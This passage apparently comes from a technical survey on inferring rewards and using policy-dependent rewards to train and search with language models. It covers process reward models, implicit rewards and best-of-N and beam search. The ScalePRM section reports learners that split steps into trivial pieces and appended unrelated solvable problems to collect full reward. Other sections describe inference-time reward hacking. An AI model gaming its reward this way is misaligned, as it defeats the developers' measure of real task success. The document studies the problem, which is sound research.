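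The two analyses also measure harm differently. Suppose going left is worth only 0.01 more than going right. A soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1 then goes left 50.25% of the time, and under the opposite reward it would go left 49.75% of the time. An observer needs roughly 108,000 choices to tell these rewards apart with 95% reliability. A learner trained on the wrong reward loses 0.01, which is negligible in absolute terms but is the entire difference between the best and worst choice. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores scale, so by that measure the error is as large as possible. For this reason, they find that no continuous behavioural model is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because shaping can make a reward larger without changing how much the choice of policy matters.

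The proportional guarantee applies to a narrow range of demonstrators. Villin and colleagues require the demonstrator's reward to be very close to the true one. With the settings of their experiments, the parameters can differ by only about 0.000005 in the directions that the environments reveal, while the whole parameter vector can have a length of up to 1. This limit is a condition for the proof, so the method may tolerate larger differences in practice. The framework does not cover deterministic demonstrators.

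### Planning over a deliberately short horizon

With unlimited data, a wrong model has no advantage. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator's policy leaves the optimal policies ambiguous under the correct model, no wrong model can be robust. With little data, a wrong model can be better. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a deterministic demonstrator who is optimal for a discount factor γ_0. They infer the reward with a smaller factor γ, then use the same γ to compute a policy. For N demonstrated state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and R_max, their Theorem 4.1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's loss under the true reward and γ_0 is at most

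2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √( log(|S||Π_γ|/(2δ)) / (2N) ) + R_max · (γ_0 − γ)/((1 − γ_0)(1 − γ)).

Here |S| is the number of states and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ for some permitted reward. The first term is the error from inferring the reward from limited data. The second is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, which is zero when γ = γ_0.

The trade-off is easier to see in terms of the effective number of steps, h = 1/(1 − γ). The second term equals R_max · (h_0 − h), where h_0 is the true horizon, so each extra step reduces it by R_max. The first term grows at least as fast as h². If |Π_γ| stays the same, the best horizon grows in proportion to √N until it reaches h_0.

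The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With 100 states, four actions, a true horizon of 100 steps, R_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and every deterministic policy counted, the bound favours a horizon of ten steps only when there are about 116,000 demonstrated pairs. Even then, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 95, out of a possible 100.

Xu and colleagues also argue that a longer horizon makes more policies possible, so the method overfits more easily. Their definition does not quite support this, because it permits any reward with a single best immediate action in each state, such as a reward of 1 for whatever a given policy does and 0 for everything else. That reward makes the policy optimal at every discount factor, so the number of possible policies does not change with the horizon. The argument would require a narrower class of rewards, such as weighted sums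 of a few features. But even if the number of policies stays constant, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² favours a short horizon when data is scarce.

Xu and colleagues chose the horizon by adding cross-validation to two existing algorithms, one of them maximum-entropy IRL. They set some demonstrations aside and picked the discount factor that best predicted them. Their experiments on four tasks agreed with the analysis. A horizon shorter than the true one often gave better results in less time, especially with few demonstrations.

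This is consistent with the three-state example because Xu and colleagues evaluate the reward and the discount factor as a pair. Their guarantee does not cover a learner that takes the reward from that pair but plans with the true discount factor.

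## Which rewards depend on a policy, and what is lost or gained by that?

When a language model writes text, the dynamics are known and deterministic and developers usually do not discount, so two of the errors that can spoil an inferred reward disappear. But many of the rewards that developers use for language models still depend on one particular model's probabilities or rollouts, and developers often use those rewards to train or judge a different model.

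### Writing as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt x plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends the action to the state. In mathematics, an action can also be a whole step, such as one line of a solution. When the answer is complete, a checker compares it with the known result and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

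Appending a token to the text works the same way for every model, so replacing the model changes the policy but not the dynamics. Agents that shop on websites or talk to people are different, because their environment responds to what they do.

A single reward at the end of a long answer gives a learner little information about which steps helped. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step instead. Human annotators can provide its training labels, but they are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to compute step scores from language models, which makes the reward depend on a policy.

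### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels a solution step by having a second model, the completer μ, write eight endings from it. The soft label is the share of endings that reach the right answer, which estimates Q_μ(s, a). The hard label is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1 − (1 − Q_μ)^8. If the completer succeeds 20% of the time after a step, the step gets a positive hard label 83% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained their process reward model on hard labels because these were easier to implement.

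Both labels measure how well the completer, a model with seven billion parameters, can finish a solution from a given point. They can therefore be low for a correct step that it can't continue to the right answer, and high for a mistake that it often corrects. The PRM was still useful for other models. Using it as the reward raised Mistral-7B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for a reward model that scored only finished answers. The same PRM raised LLaMA2-7B's score from 19.2% to 21.6%, compared with 20.8%. A PRM trained on such labels was also tested at choosing among 256 answers from DeepSeek-67B, a far larger model than the completer. It chose a correct answer for 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for the model that scored only finished answers.

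### Progress under a prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. This is the advantage A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s) of a fixed model μ, which they call the prover. The learner π receives, for each step,

Q_π(s, a) + α · A_μ(s, a),

where α sets the weight of the prover. If the prover were the learner itself, this would equal (1 + α)Q_π(s, a) − αV_π(s). Since V_π(s) is the same for every step available in s, the prover would only rescale the average update.

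A prover has advantages near zero if it solves the problem from almost anywhere or if it almost never solves it. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded learners with the Q-values of strong provers, the learners ended up merely rephrasing the question. A suitable prover can be built by letting the original model try K times and keeping the best attempt, which raises a success probability of q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. With K = 4, success rates of 5% and 10% after two different steps become 19% and 34%, so the steps are easier to tell apart. If K is 32, rates of 30% and 50% both become practically 100%, so the steps can barely be told apart.

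In text, taking a step leads to exactly one next state, so A_μ is potential shaping with V_μ as the potential. If the learner added up these terms over the rest of the answer, the shaping would preserve its optimal policies, but on average it would not change the direction of learning. The formula above gives each step only its own advantage, so the prover can influence the direction of learning, but the learner's optimal policies are no longer guaranteed to be preserved.

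Suppose a problem has two possible first steps, A and B. The prover solves it 90% of the time after A and 20% after B, but the learner solves it 30% of the time after A and 80% after B. If α is above about 0.71, the formula gives the learner more reward for choosing A. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend provers that distinguish clearly between the learner's steps without ranking them very differently from how the learner's own advantages rank them.

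### Implicit rewards

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, do without step labels. They start with two copies of a language model. The reference π_ref stays fixed, while training changes π_φ. The reward for an answer y is

r_φ(y) = β log(π_φ(y)/π_ref(y)),

where β is a positive constant. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so r_φ(y) is a sum of log-ratios, one per token, and each of them can serve as that token's score.

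Training requires labels only for whole answers. In the cross-entropy version, the predicted probability that y is correct is σ(r_φ(y)), where σ is the logistic function. In the pairwise version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the predicted probability that y_1 is better than y_2 is σ(r_φ(y_1) − r_φ(y_2)). The cross-entropy version needed about 39 times less computation than labelling steps by rollouts. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for any method that learns step scores without step labels.

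Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, keep training π_φ alongside the learner. In their method, PRIME, the learner, π_φ and π_ref all start as the same model, so every token's reward is zero at first. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner writes several answers to each prompt, and a checker grades them.
2. A filter selects prompts according to how often the learner solved them.
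3. π_φ takes a cross-entropy training step on the graded answers.
4. The learner trains on the checker's grades and the token rewards together.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also changes the reference policy. Its method, iStar, trains agents that act over several turns and treats each turn, including the agent's reasoning, as one action. The reward for an action is β log(π_φ/π_old), where π_φ is trained on pairs of episodes in which one went better than the other, and π_old is the learner's policy just before the current update. AIRL's training signal, f − log π, has the same form.

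| Method | Policies behind the step score | Do they change while the learner trains? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the completer | no |
| Setlur and colleagues | the prover and the learner | only the learner |
| Yuan and colleagues | π_φ and π_ref | no |
| Cui and colleagues (PRIME) | π_φ and π_ref | only π_φ |
| Liu and colleagues (iStar) | π_φ and the learner's previous policy | both |

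### What a perfectly trained implicit reward equals

An implicit reward contains two policies, but it can still be policy-independent in the outcome sense. Suppose every finished answer has a true reward r*(y), and whoever labels the pairs prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(r*(y_1) − r*(y_2)). With unlimited data on every answer that the reference could write, the pairwise loss is smallest when the differences in r_φ equal the differences in r*. The two rewards can then differ only by an amount that is the same for all answers to a prompt:

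β log(π_φ(y)/π_ref(y)) = r*(y) − c(x).

The probabilities under π_φ must sum to one, which fixes the constant:

c(x) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β).

This is a soft value of the prompt, with the reference's probabilities as weights. Solving for π_φ gives π_φ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β), divided by a constant. By the same calculation as for the soft-optimal policy, this is the unique policy that maximises the average true reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference.

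When two answers to the same prompt compete, c(x) cancels, so the implicit reward ranks them correctly whichever generator wrote them. It cancels in training too. Take any new base model μ and train it on the implicit reward with a penalty of weight τ for moving away from μ. The optimal policy is proportional to

μ(y) exp((r*(y) − c(x))/τ),

and the factor exp(−c(x)/τ) disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The new learner ends up exactly where the true reward would have taken it. Comparisons between prompts are not safe, because c(x) is larger for prompts that the reference finds easy, and a correct answer to such a prompt gets a lower score.

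A checker that never errs is a limiting case, in which the ideal difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is infinite. For the cross-entropy version with answers sampled from the reference, the best π_φ is the reference with all its wrong answers removed. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, each right answer has a reward of β log(1/p). With p = 0.45 and β = 0.05 (the value of β used by Yuan and colleagues), the reward is 0.04, and σ(0.04) is 51%. The rewards still rank right answers above wrong ones, but σ of the reward is useless as the probability that an answer is correct.

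The derivation depends on text having deterministic dynamics. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues also study, an agent may succeed because its partner happens to reply helpfully. The log-ratios cover only the agent's actions, so in general they cannot add up to a true reward that also depends on the partner's replies.

### Scores for unfinished answers

Search procedures and some training methods also use the scores of answers that are not yet finished. Add up the log-ratios of the first t tokens and call the result q_t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

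q_t = β log E[exp(r_φ(y)/β)],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference would finish the answer. The proof takes one step. For any ending z, exp(r_φ(y)/β) is the probability ratio of the first t tokens times π_φ(z)/π_ref(z). Averaging this second ratio over the reference's endings gives Σ_z π_φ(z), which is 1, and only the ratio of the first t tokens remains.

So the score of an unfinished answer is a soft value computed as if the reference will write the rest. In the example with two openings, suppose that the reference behaves like the prover and chooses each opening half the time, and that β = 1. The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

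| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solves the problem | 90% | 20% |
| Score of the opening | 0.27 | −0.37 |
| Score of a finished right answer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Score of a finished wrong answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| New generator solves the problem | 30% | 80% |

The scores of finished answers are right for both the reference model and the new generator. The scores of the openings are right for the reference, but using them to choose an opening for the new generator leads to the one from which it usually fails. A learner that adds up the scores over the whole answer avoids this problem, because the total is the score of the finished answer.

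For a fixed r_φ, q_t lies between the average and the maximum reward of the endings the reference model can produce. It approaches the average for large β and the maximum for small β. Yuan and colleagues suggest that q_t could be more accurate than rollout labels, since hard labels overestimate a step's value and soft labels tend to underestimate it on difficult problems. But a value between an overestimate and an underestimate can still be inaccurate. The identity also holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it provides no evidence that r_φ is close to the true reward.

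Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training constrains only the total score of a finished answer, while users read the scores of its parts. Many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit the same label. With perfect training on every possible answer, only one division would fit, because the probabilities of all complete answers determine the probability of each token. Real training sets contain a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the ambiguity comes from limited data.

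Their remedy gives every partial answer the same label as the finished answer, then trains the average log-ratio per token up to that point to predict the label. The score therefore estimates whether the model that wrote the training answers will succeed from there, and explicitly depends on that model's policy. Gao and colleagues compared both kinds of training on choosing among finished answers and on finding errors in written solutions.

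| Base model and training | Choosing answers (accuracy, %) | Finding errors (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, whole answers only | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, every beginning | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, whole answers only | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, every beginning | 46.8 | 45.6 |

With the larger model, the new training improved only the scores for parts of answers, as the theory suggests. Errors were hard to find partly because the training answers had a special structure that the test solutions lacked. Even the improved scores are of little use for judging single tokens. Across 2,500 possible next tokens, the change in score from adding the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the success of one rollout from there.

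### Where imperfect training shows

Yuan and colleagues tested their implicit rewards on MATH problems with three generators, although all the training answers came from one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. Using the DPO version to choose the best of 64 answers raised accuracy from 9.6% to 28.8% for Mistral-7B, from 44.6% to 57.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 63.2% to 72.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. This is good evidence that the scores carry over to other generators. The experiment doesn't directly test the result for whole answers, because the researchers ranked each answer by its lowest-scoring step, not its total score.

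They also had each π_φ try to solve the problems itself. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 45.2%. The middle column below averages over the three generators and over choices among 4, 16 and 64 answers. KTO and NCA are two more losses for whole answers.

| Training loss | Accuracy when choosing answers (%) | Accuracy when solving problems itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
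| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a good reward model is not necessarily a good policy. With perfect training, π_φ would be the optimal policy for the true reward and would solve more problems than the reference. However it is trained, π_φ is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, given the reference and a penalty of weight β. A learner that started from Llama-3.1-8B and fully optimised the DPO reward under this penalty would therefore become π_φ, and its accuracy would fall from 45.2% to 25.8%. The DPO reward is the best of the four for choosing answers, but it fails the outcome sense of policy-independence by a wide margin.

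The likely cause is text that both models rarely produce. The labels constrain the log-ratio only on the sampled answers. When training makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, it moves their probability to other answers, which can include unsampled wrong ones. If the reference gives such an answer a probability of 10^−12 and π_φ gives it 10^−9, its implicit reward at β = 0.05 is 0.35, about nine times the 0.04 that a right answer received in the ideal case above. Such text will rarely appear when choosing among 64 ordinary answers, but optimising the reward will push a learner towards it.

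In theory, leaving π_ref out of the scores should also cause errors, because the reward becomes β log π_φ(y), which favours answers that are already likely under the reference. The log-policy is a valid reward for an agent with an ordinary entropy bonus, but here the penalty is relative to the reference. In practice, omitting π_ref changed the best-of-64 results by at most one percentage point.

### Denser credit

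The argument for policy-dependent rewards is that they help the current learner. According to Setlur and colleagues, earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. Learners trained with their prover's advantages ended more than 7% more accurate than those trained on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The rewards kept helping even after the learner overtook the fixed prover, which happened within a few updates. A prover with two billion parameters was the best choice even for a learner with nine billion.

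PRIME needed 40% as many training steps as the same algorithm with outcome rewards to reach the same training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME matched the outcome-reward run in about half the time.

It is less clear that PRIME's advantage comes from crediting the right tokens. In the simplest version that Cui and colleagues tested, the learner weights its update for token t by the checker's grade plus the implicit rewards of that token and all later ones. These rewards add up to

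r_φ(y) − q_{t−1},

the score of the finished answer minus the score of the text before token t. The second term is the same for every token the learner could choose at that point, so it can reduce noise but has no effect on the average update. On average, then, PRIME adds a second grade for the whole answer. Cui and colleagues also tried using the checker's grade minus q_{t−1}, which keeps the token-level term but drops the second grade, and it worked much less well. This suggests that the second grade accounts for much of the gain.

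iStar gives each action credit for its own score only, so its step scores can change the direction of learning, like Setlur and colleagues' prover. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it raised the success rate of a standard algorithm from 77.4% to 86.5%, while PRIME reached 81.5%. On a visual box-pushing puzzle it raised the rate from 86.3% to 91.7%.

### Keeping up with the learner

A frozen reward also becomes less reliable as the learner's answers move away from those the reward was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that when a method adds up step rewards, their errors add up too, and the learner can exploit steps whose scores are too high. A reward model that keeps training on the learner's own answers may correct such scores.

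Cui and colleagues tested this by training an implicit reward model on 500,000 additional examples and then freezing it. Its accuracy in telling the learner's right answers from wrong ones started high and fell steadily. When they let the same model continue training on the learner's answers, its accuracy rose and the learner did better. Starting π_φ as a copy of the initial learner, with no prior reward training, worked better still. They suspect that the reward model benefits from training only on the learner's own answers.

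Updating the reference during training can also help. With perfect training, this would change the scores of finished answers only through c(x), while the scores of unfinished answers would come to depend on how the learner currently continues them. Gao and colleagues tested both a fixed reference and one updated to the learner's latest policy in their own training method. Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy on five mathematical tests was 15.2% with the fixed reference and 16.7% with the updated one.

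Updating a reward model during training is also risky. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, simple updates drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance, and the learner ended up worse than one with a frozen reward. The labels are badly unbalanced because the learner's answers are nearly all right on an easy prompt and nearly all wrong on a hard one. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome and accounting for each prompt's success rate solved the problem.

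A reward that changes with the policy may also be of little use to other learners once training ends. When nearly all of an iStar agent's episodes succeed, few pairs remain to learn from, and a perfectly fitted reward would be close to zero for almost everything the agent does. If both models were frozen at that point, a new learner trained on their reward would face much the same problem as one trained on GAIL's final discriminator.

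## What does a search procedure need from a reward?

A reward can also guide a search, in which a generator proposes many steps or answers and a program keeps those with the highest reward. The search does not change the generator. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a search reward as a temporary signal for one problem, whereas training turns rewards into lasting changes in the model. A reward that is good for training can still be bad for search, because a search often has to judge a step at once, while a learner has many episodes in which to find out where the step leads.

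### Three search methods

In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores individual steps, the program needs a rule for combining an answer's step scores into one. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares using the lowest step score, the last step score and the average.

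Beam search uses the scores before the answers are complete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a version in which the generator writes K candidates for the next step and the program keeps the b best partial answers, where b is the beam width. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each, and the cycle repeats. The program never returns to a partial answer it has dropped.

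Monte Carlo tree search can return to an option it has neglected. It stores partial solutions in a tree and repeats four phases, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program moves down the tree, each time taking the action with the largest Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s)/N(s, a)). Here Q is the estimated return of the action, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the program has tried the action, and c sets the weight of exploration.
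2. Expansion: at the edge of the tree, the generator proposes new steps.
3. Simulation: the program continues from a new step to the end and scores the result.
4. Backpropagation: the program updates the estimates and counts along the path.

Some versions replace the simulation with a learned estimate. For example, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a value function to give each new node a starting value.

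If the program has tried each route in the small world once, averaging the results gives S a value of 6.5, although the best route gives 10. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) calls this error search control bias, because it comes from the search's early choices. Taking the maximum gives 10, but the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. According to Wei and colleagues, searches in mathematics typically average the results, while searches for working code typically take the maximum.

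### What shaping does to a search

Potential shaping preserves optimal policies, but it changes the score of each step. The table applies three potentials to the small world. The last two are zero except at the state named.

| | Original reward | Optimal values | 20 at B | 20 at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| S, right | 3 | −7 | 23 | 3 |
| A, go | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| B, go | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
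| Route with the highest total | left | left | left | left |
| Route a width-one beam takes | right | left | right | left |
| Route with the highest lowest step | tie | left | left | right |

Best-of-N works equally well with all four rewards if it ranks complete routes by their totals. But a width-one beam using the original reward takes the 3 at once, drops A, and never reaches the 10. With the optimal values as potential, it goes left to A and gets the 10. The potential does not have to be exact, since the beam goes left whenever the potential of A exceeds that of B by more than 3. A potential of 20 at B widens B's lead over A to 23 against 0. A beam of width two keeps both routes, so it finds the 10 without shaping.

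Ranking routes by their lowest step can favor the wrong one. A potential of 20 at A steers the beam correctly, but the last step must then offset the overestimate, so the lowest step on the left route is −10 and the right-hand route wins. In practice, the effect of the ranking rule can depend on the step scorer. Liu and colleagues picked the highest-scoring answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With Skywork-PRM-7B, accuracy was 83.0% using the lowest step, 84.4% using the last and 85.8% using the average. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it stayed between 87.4% and 87.8%.

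Shaping does not affect tree search if the simulations run to the end, because it then changes the estimates for all actions in a state by the same amount. Rescaling does affect tree search, although it does not change which policy is optimal when there is no entropy bonus. With c = 1, the selection rule goes right on only one of 1,000 visits to S. If we divide every reward by 100, the exploration term counts for more, and the rule goes right on about 250 of the visits.

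Sorg and colleagues explain why shaping helps a search that stops early. Over a path of H steps, the shaped rewards add up to the original rewards plus

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0).

Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential Φ of a path's final state to its return and subtracts the potential of its starting state. The subtracted term is the same for every path from the same start. The added term estimates the value of what lies beyond the point where the search stopped, as leaf evaluation has long done in chess programs. If Φ is the optimal value, a planner that computes exact expectations chooses optimally no matter how few steps it looks ahead. But *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that when a path is cut off, its shaped return depends on its final state. This can bias a comparison between finished answers and answers cut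 off at a length limit.

Optimal values are not always the best aid to search. Sampling-based planners make errors throughout the tree, but shaping can correct a path's total reward only according to where the path ends. Sorg and colleagues found that rewards tuned for such planners, without being restricted to shaping, could outperform even the best leaf evaluation. These rewards need not preserve the optimal policy, so the reward that works best for a limited search may misdescribe the goal.

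Learning algorithms can also be short-sighted. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne et al., 2023) compares how DQN, a standard algorithm, learns from three rewards with the same optimal policy in a grid of 25 cells. Over 500 runs, DQN learned faster with a shaped reward than with the original. With a reward from maximum-entropy IRL, it got stuck and never reached the goal. The shaping used the true optimal values, so the experiment shows that a good potential can speed up learning but doesn't show how to find one.

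The value information that helps a short-sighted search can also stop a reward from transferring, as it did when the two actions at S were swapped. Searching further ahead does not help in that case, because the stored rewards are out of date.

### Value for which generator?

In text generation the dynamics never change, so stored values do not go out of date in this way. But optimal values are of little use there. Almost any partial solution can still lead to a right answer, if only because the next line could correct the mistake and start again. The optimal value is therefore close to its maximum nearly everywhere and cannot separate good steps from bad ones. Beam search needs an estimate of how likely its own generator is to succeed from each partial solution, and that depends on the generator's policy.

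In the earlier example with two openings, a width-one beam search guided by the reference's success rates would choose opening A, from which the new generator succeeds only 30% of the time. Best-of-N with reliable scores for finished answers avoids this problem because it doesn't score partial answers, whose success rates depend on which generator completes them.

A scorer could instead judge only whether a step is correct, which does not depend on who finishes the answer. Yu, Li and Wang distinguish such process reward models from outcome value models, which predict whether a partial answer will end in a right one. But a correct step, such as one that rephrases the question, may make no progress. The distinction is also weaker in practice, because the process reward models in their experiments learned from the Math-Shepherd labels, which measure how often a completer reaches the right answer.

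### Search selects for mistakes

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail under search. Suppose a generator is right half the time, and the reward model gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. The only exception is one kind of wrong answer, which the generator writes once in 1,000 attempts and which scores 1.1. The average squared error is about 0.001. Best-of-N then gives these results:

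| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 512 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

At first, drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is right, but later it mainly makes it more likely that one is the wrong answer that the reward overrates. A learner that fully optimised this reward would write only that wrong answer, so the reward fails the outcome sense of policy-independence despite its low average error.

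Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into general bounds. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the generator's answers, and let C measure how poorly the generator covers the answers of a better policy. If that policy writes only the generator's right answers, C is one divided by the generator's success rate. They prove that for any selection method there is a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

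¼ √(C · ε²).

If the average squared error is 0.01 and the generator succeeds 1% of the time, C is 100 and the worst-case loss is at least 0.25, where a right answer is worth 1. A low average error therefore gives the weakest guarantee on hard problems, where search would be most useful.

For best-of-N, they bound the loss, up to constant factors, by

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as good answers become easier to find among the samples. The second grows with N, and a matching lower bound shows that such growth really occurs in some problems. The best N depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown and differ between prompts.

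Their remedy still draws many answers, but it accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, rather than taking the best. A very high score can therefore multiply a rare answer's probability only by a limited factor. In the example above, with the regularisation parameter β at 0.1, the chosen answer is right 99.7% of the time however many samples the method draws. Even if the faulty answer scored 2 instead of 1.1, the figure would be 98.8%.

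A related method, soft best-of-N, picks a sample with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this method as a compromise between ordinary sampling and taking the maximum. With many samples and a temperature of 0.1, the method's accuracy falls from 99.5% to 2% when the faulty answer's score rises from 1.1 to 2. Huang and colleagues report that exponential weighting can fail to meet their guarantee at every temperature.

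### How large is the effect?

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured best-of-N with up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They also tried a penalty for unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer is the penalty. They trained this network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

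| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The decline is clear on all three tests, and the penalty reduces it. But choosing the most typical answer without using the reward beat the reward model in every case, so the experiment partly measures how poor this reward model was for these tasks. The MATH-500 scores are also strangely low. Liu and colleagues report 41.4% for the same generator without search, so something besides the choice of answer probably lowered accuracy.

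The penalty makes the score less policy-independent, because the network learns what is typical from one generator. A new generator with a different style might lose points for its style until somebody retrains the network.

Search can only choose among the answers that the generator writes, while a learner can change what it writes to suit the reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that learners split simple operations into many trivial steps because 40% of their reward depended on the average step score. Without rules on answer format, learners that failed the given problem also received full reward by appending an unrelated one that they could solve.

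### When the scorer discards every good path

Beam search gives a faulty score more chances to do harm, because one bad selection can discard every partial answer that could have led to a right one. Yu, Li and Wang compared it with repeated sampling, which generates complete answers without guidance. They counted a problem as solved if at least one complete answer was right. The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, on MATH problems of increasing difficulty, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator.

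| Scorer and number of complete answers | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 answer | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 answers | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 answer | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 answers | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Guidance helps at every level with a single answer but hurts at every level with 32, even though beam search generated eight candidates for each partial answer it kept. To find out why, the researchers had the generator finish the discarded partial answers several times. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome value model, the beam at some point contained a path that could still succeed, but the search dropped every such path. The scorers started as copies of the generator, so unfamiliarity with the generator cannot explain these failures.

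The advantage of repeated sampling depends on having a checker that can recognise the right answer among the 32 samples. Without one, the answer may again have to be selected using an imperfect reward model.

### Scorers that meet a new generator

A scorer trained on one generator's answers may be less accurate on another's. Liu and colleagues tested this with step scorers from several developers and a range of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generators. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, search guided by the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math scorers improved a good deal as the budget grew, but search guided by Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow scorers did worse than majority voting, which returns the most common answer and needs no reward. With these weaker scorers, best-of-N usually beat beam search. Liu and colleagues suggest that using a scorer unsuited to the generator to select every step traps the search in a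 poor local optimum.

The paper concludes that step scorers generalise poorly across generators, but its comparison does not isolate poor generalisation as the cause. None of the scorers was trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so both generators were new to all of them, and some scorers still performed well. Search results also improved with the scorers' general ability to find errors in written solutions. A cleaner test would compare how well the same scorer judges answers from the generator it was trained on and from a new generator of similar ability.

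The two RLHFlow scorers provide more direct evidence that a scorer can reflect the policy that generated its training data. Both started from the same language model, but one was trained on answers from a Mistral model, which averaged 237 tokens, and the other on answers from a DeepSeek model, which averaged 333. When they guided the same generator with the same search budget, the DeepSeek-trained scorer led to answers that used nearly twice as many tokens. In one case that Liu and colleagues examined, the Mistral-trained scorer favoured short answers that were wrong.

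Good scorers can still help generators whose answers they never saw in training, as the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues did in best-of-N. Weak generators benefit most. Using the best search strategy for each generator, Liu and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.0% for majority voting. They raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 83.8% to 91.8%, compared with 87.2% for majority voting. Small generators did better with step-by-step search and large ones with best-of-N, which discards answers only after the generator has finished them.

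## Can one learned reward both train a language model and guide its search?

Developers often train a language model with a checker that grades finished answers, then guide its search with a separate process reward model that scores steps. In August 2025, Jin, Zhou and colleagues proposed using one reward for both. Their method, AIRL-S, learns a step scorer by adversarial IRL while the language model trains, then uses the same scorer to guide search. In early versions of their paper, they also claim that the scorer works with any generator, which would require some form of policy-independence.

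### How AIRL-S trains its scorer

The policy and the scorer both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. No outside expert provides demonstrations. Instead, the policy attempts questions from a set of about 160,000 in mathematics and programming, and its right solutions go into a buffer, where they serve as demonstrations. Each round then has four steps:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each question in a batch.
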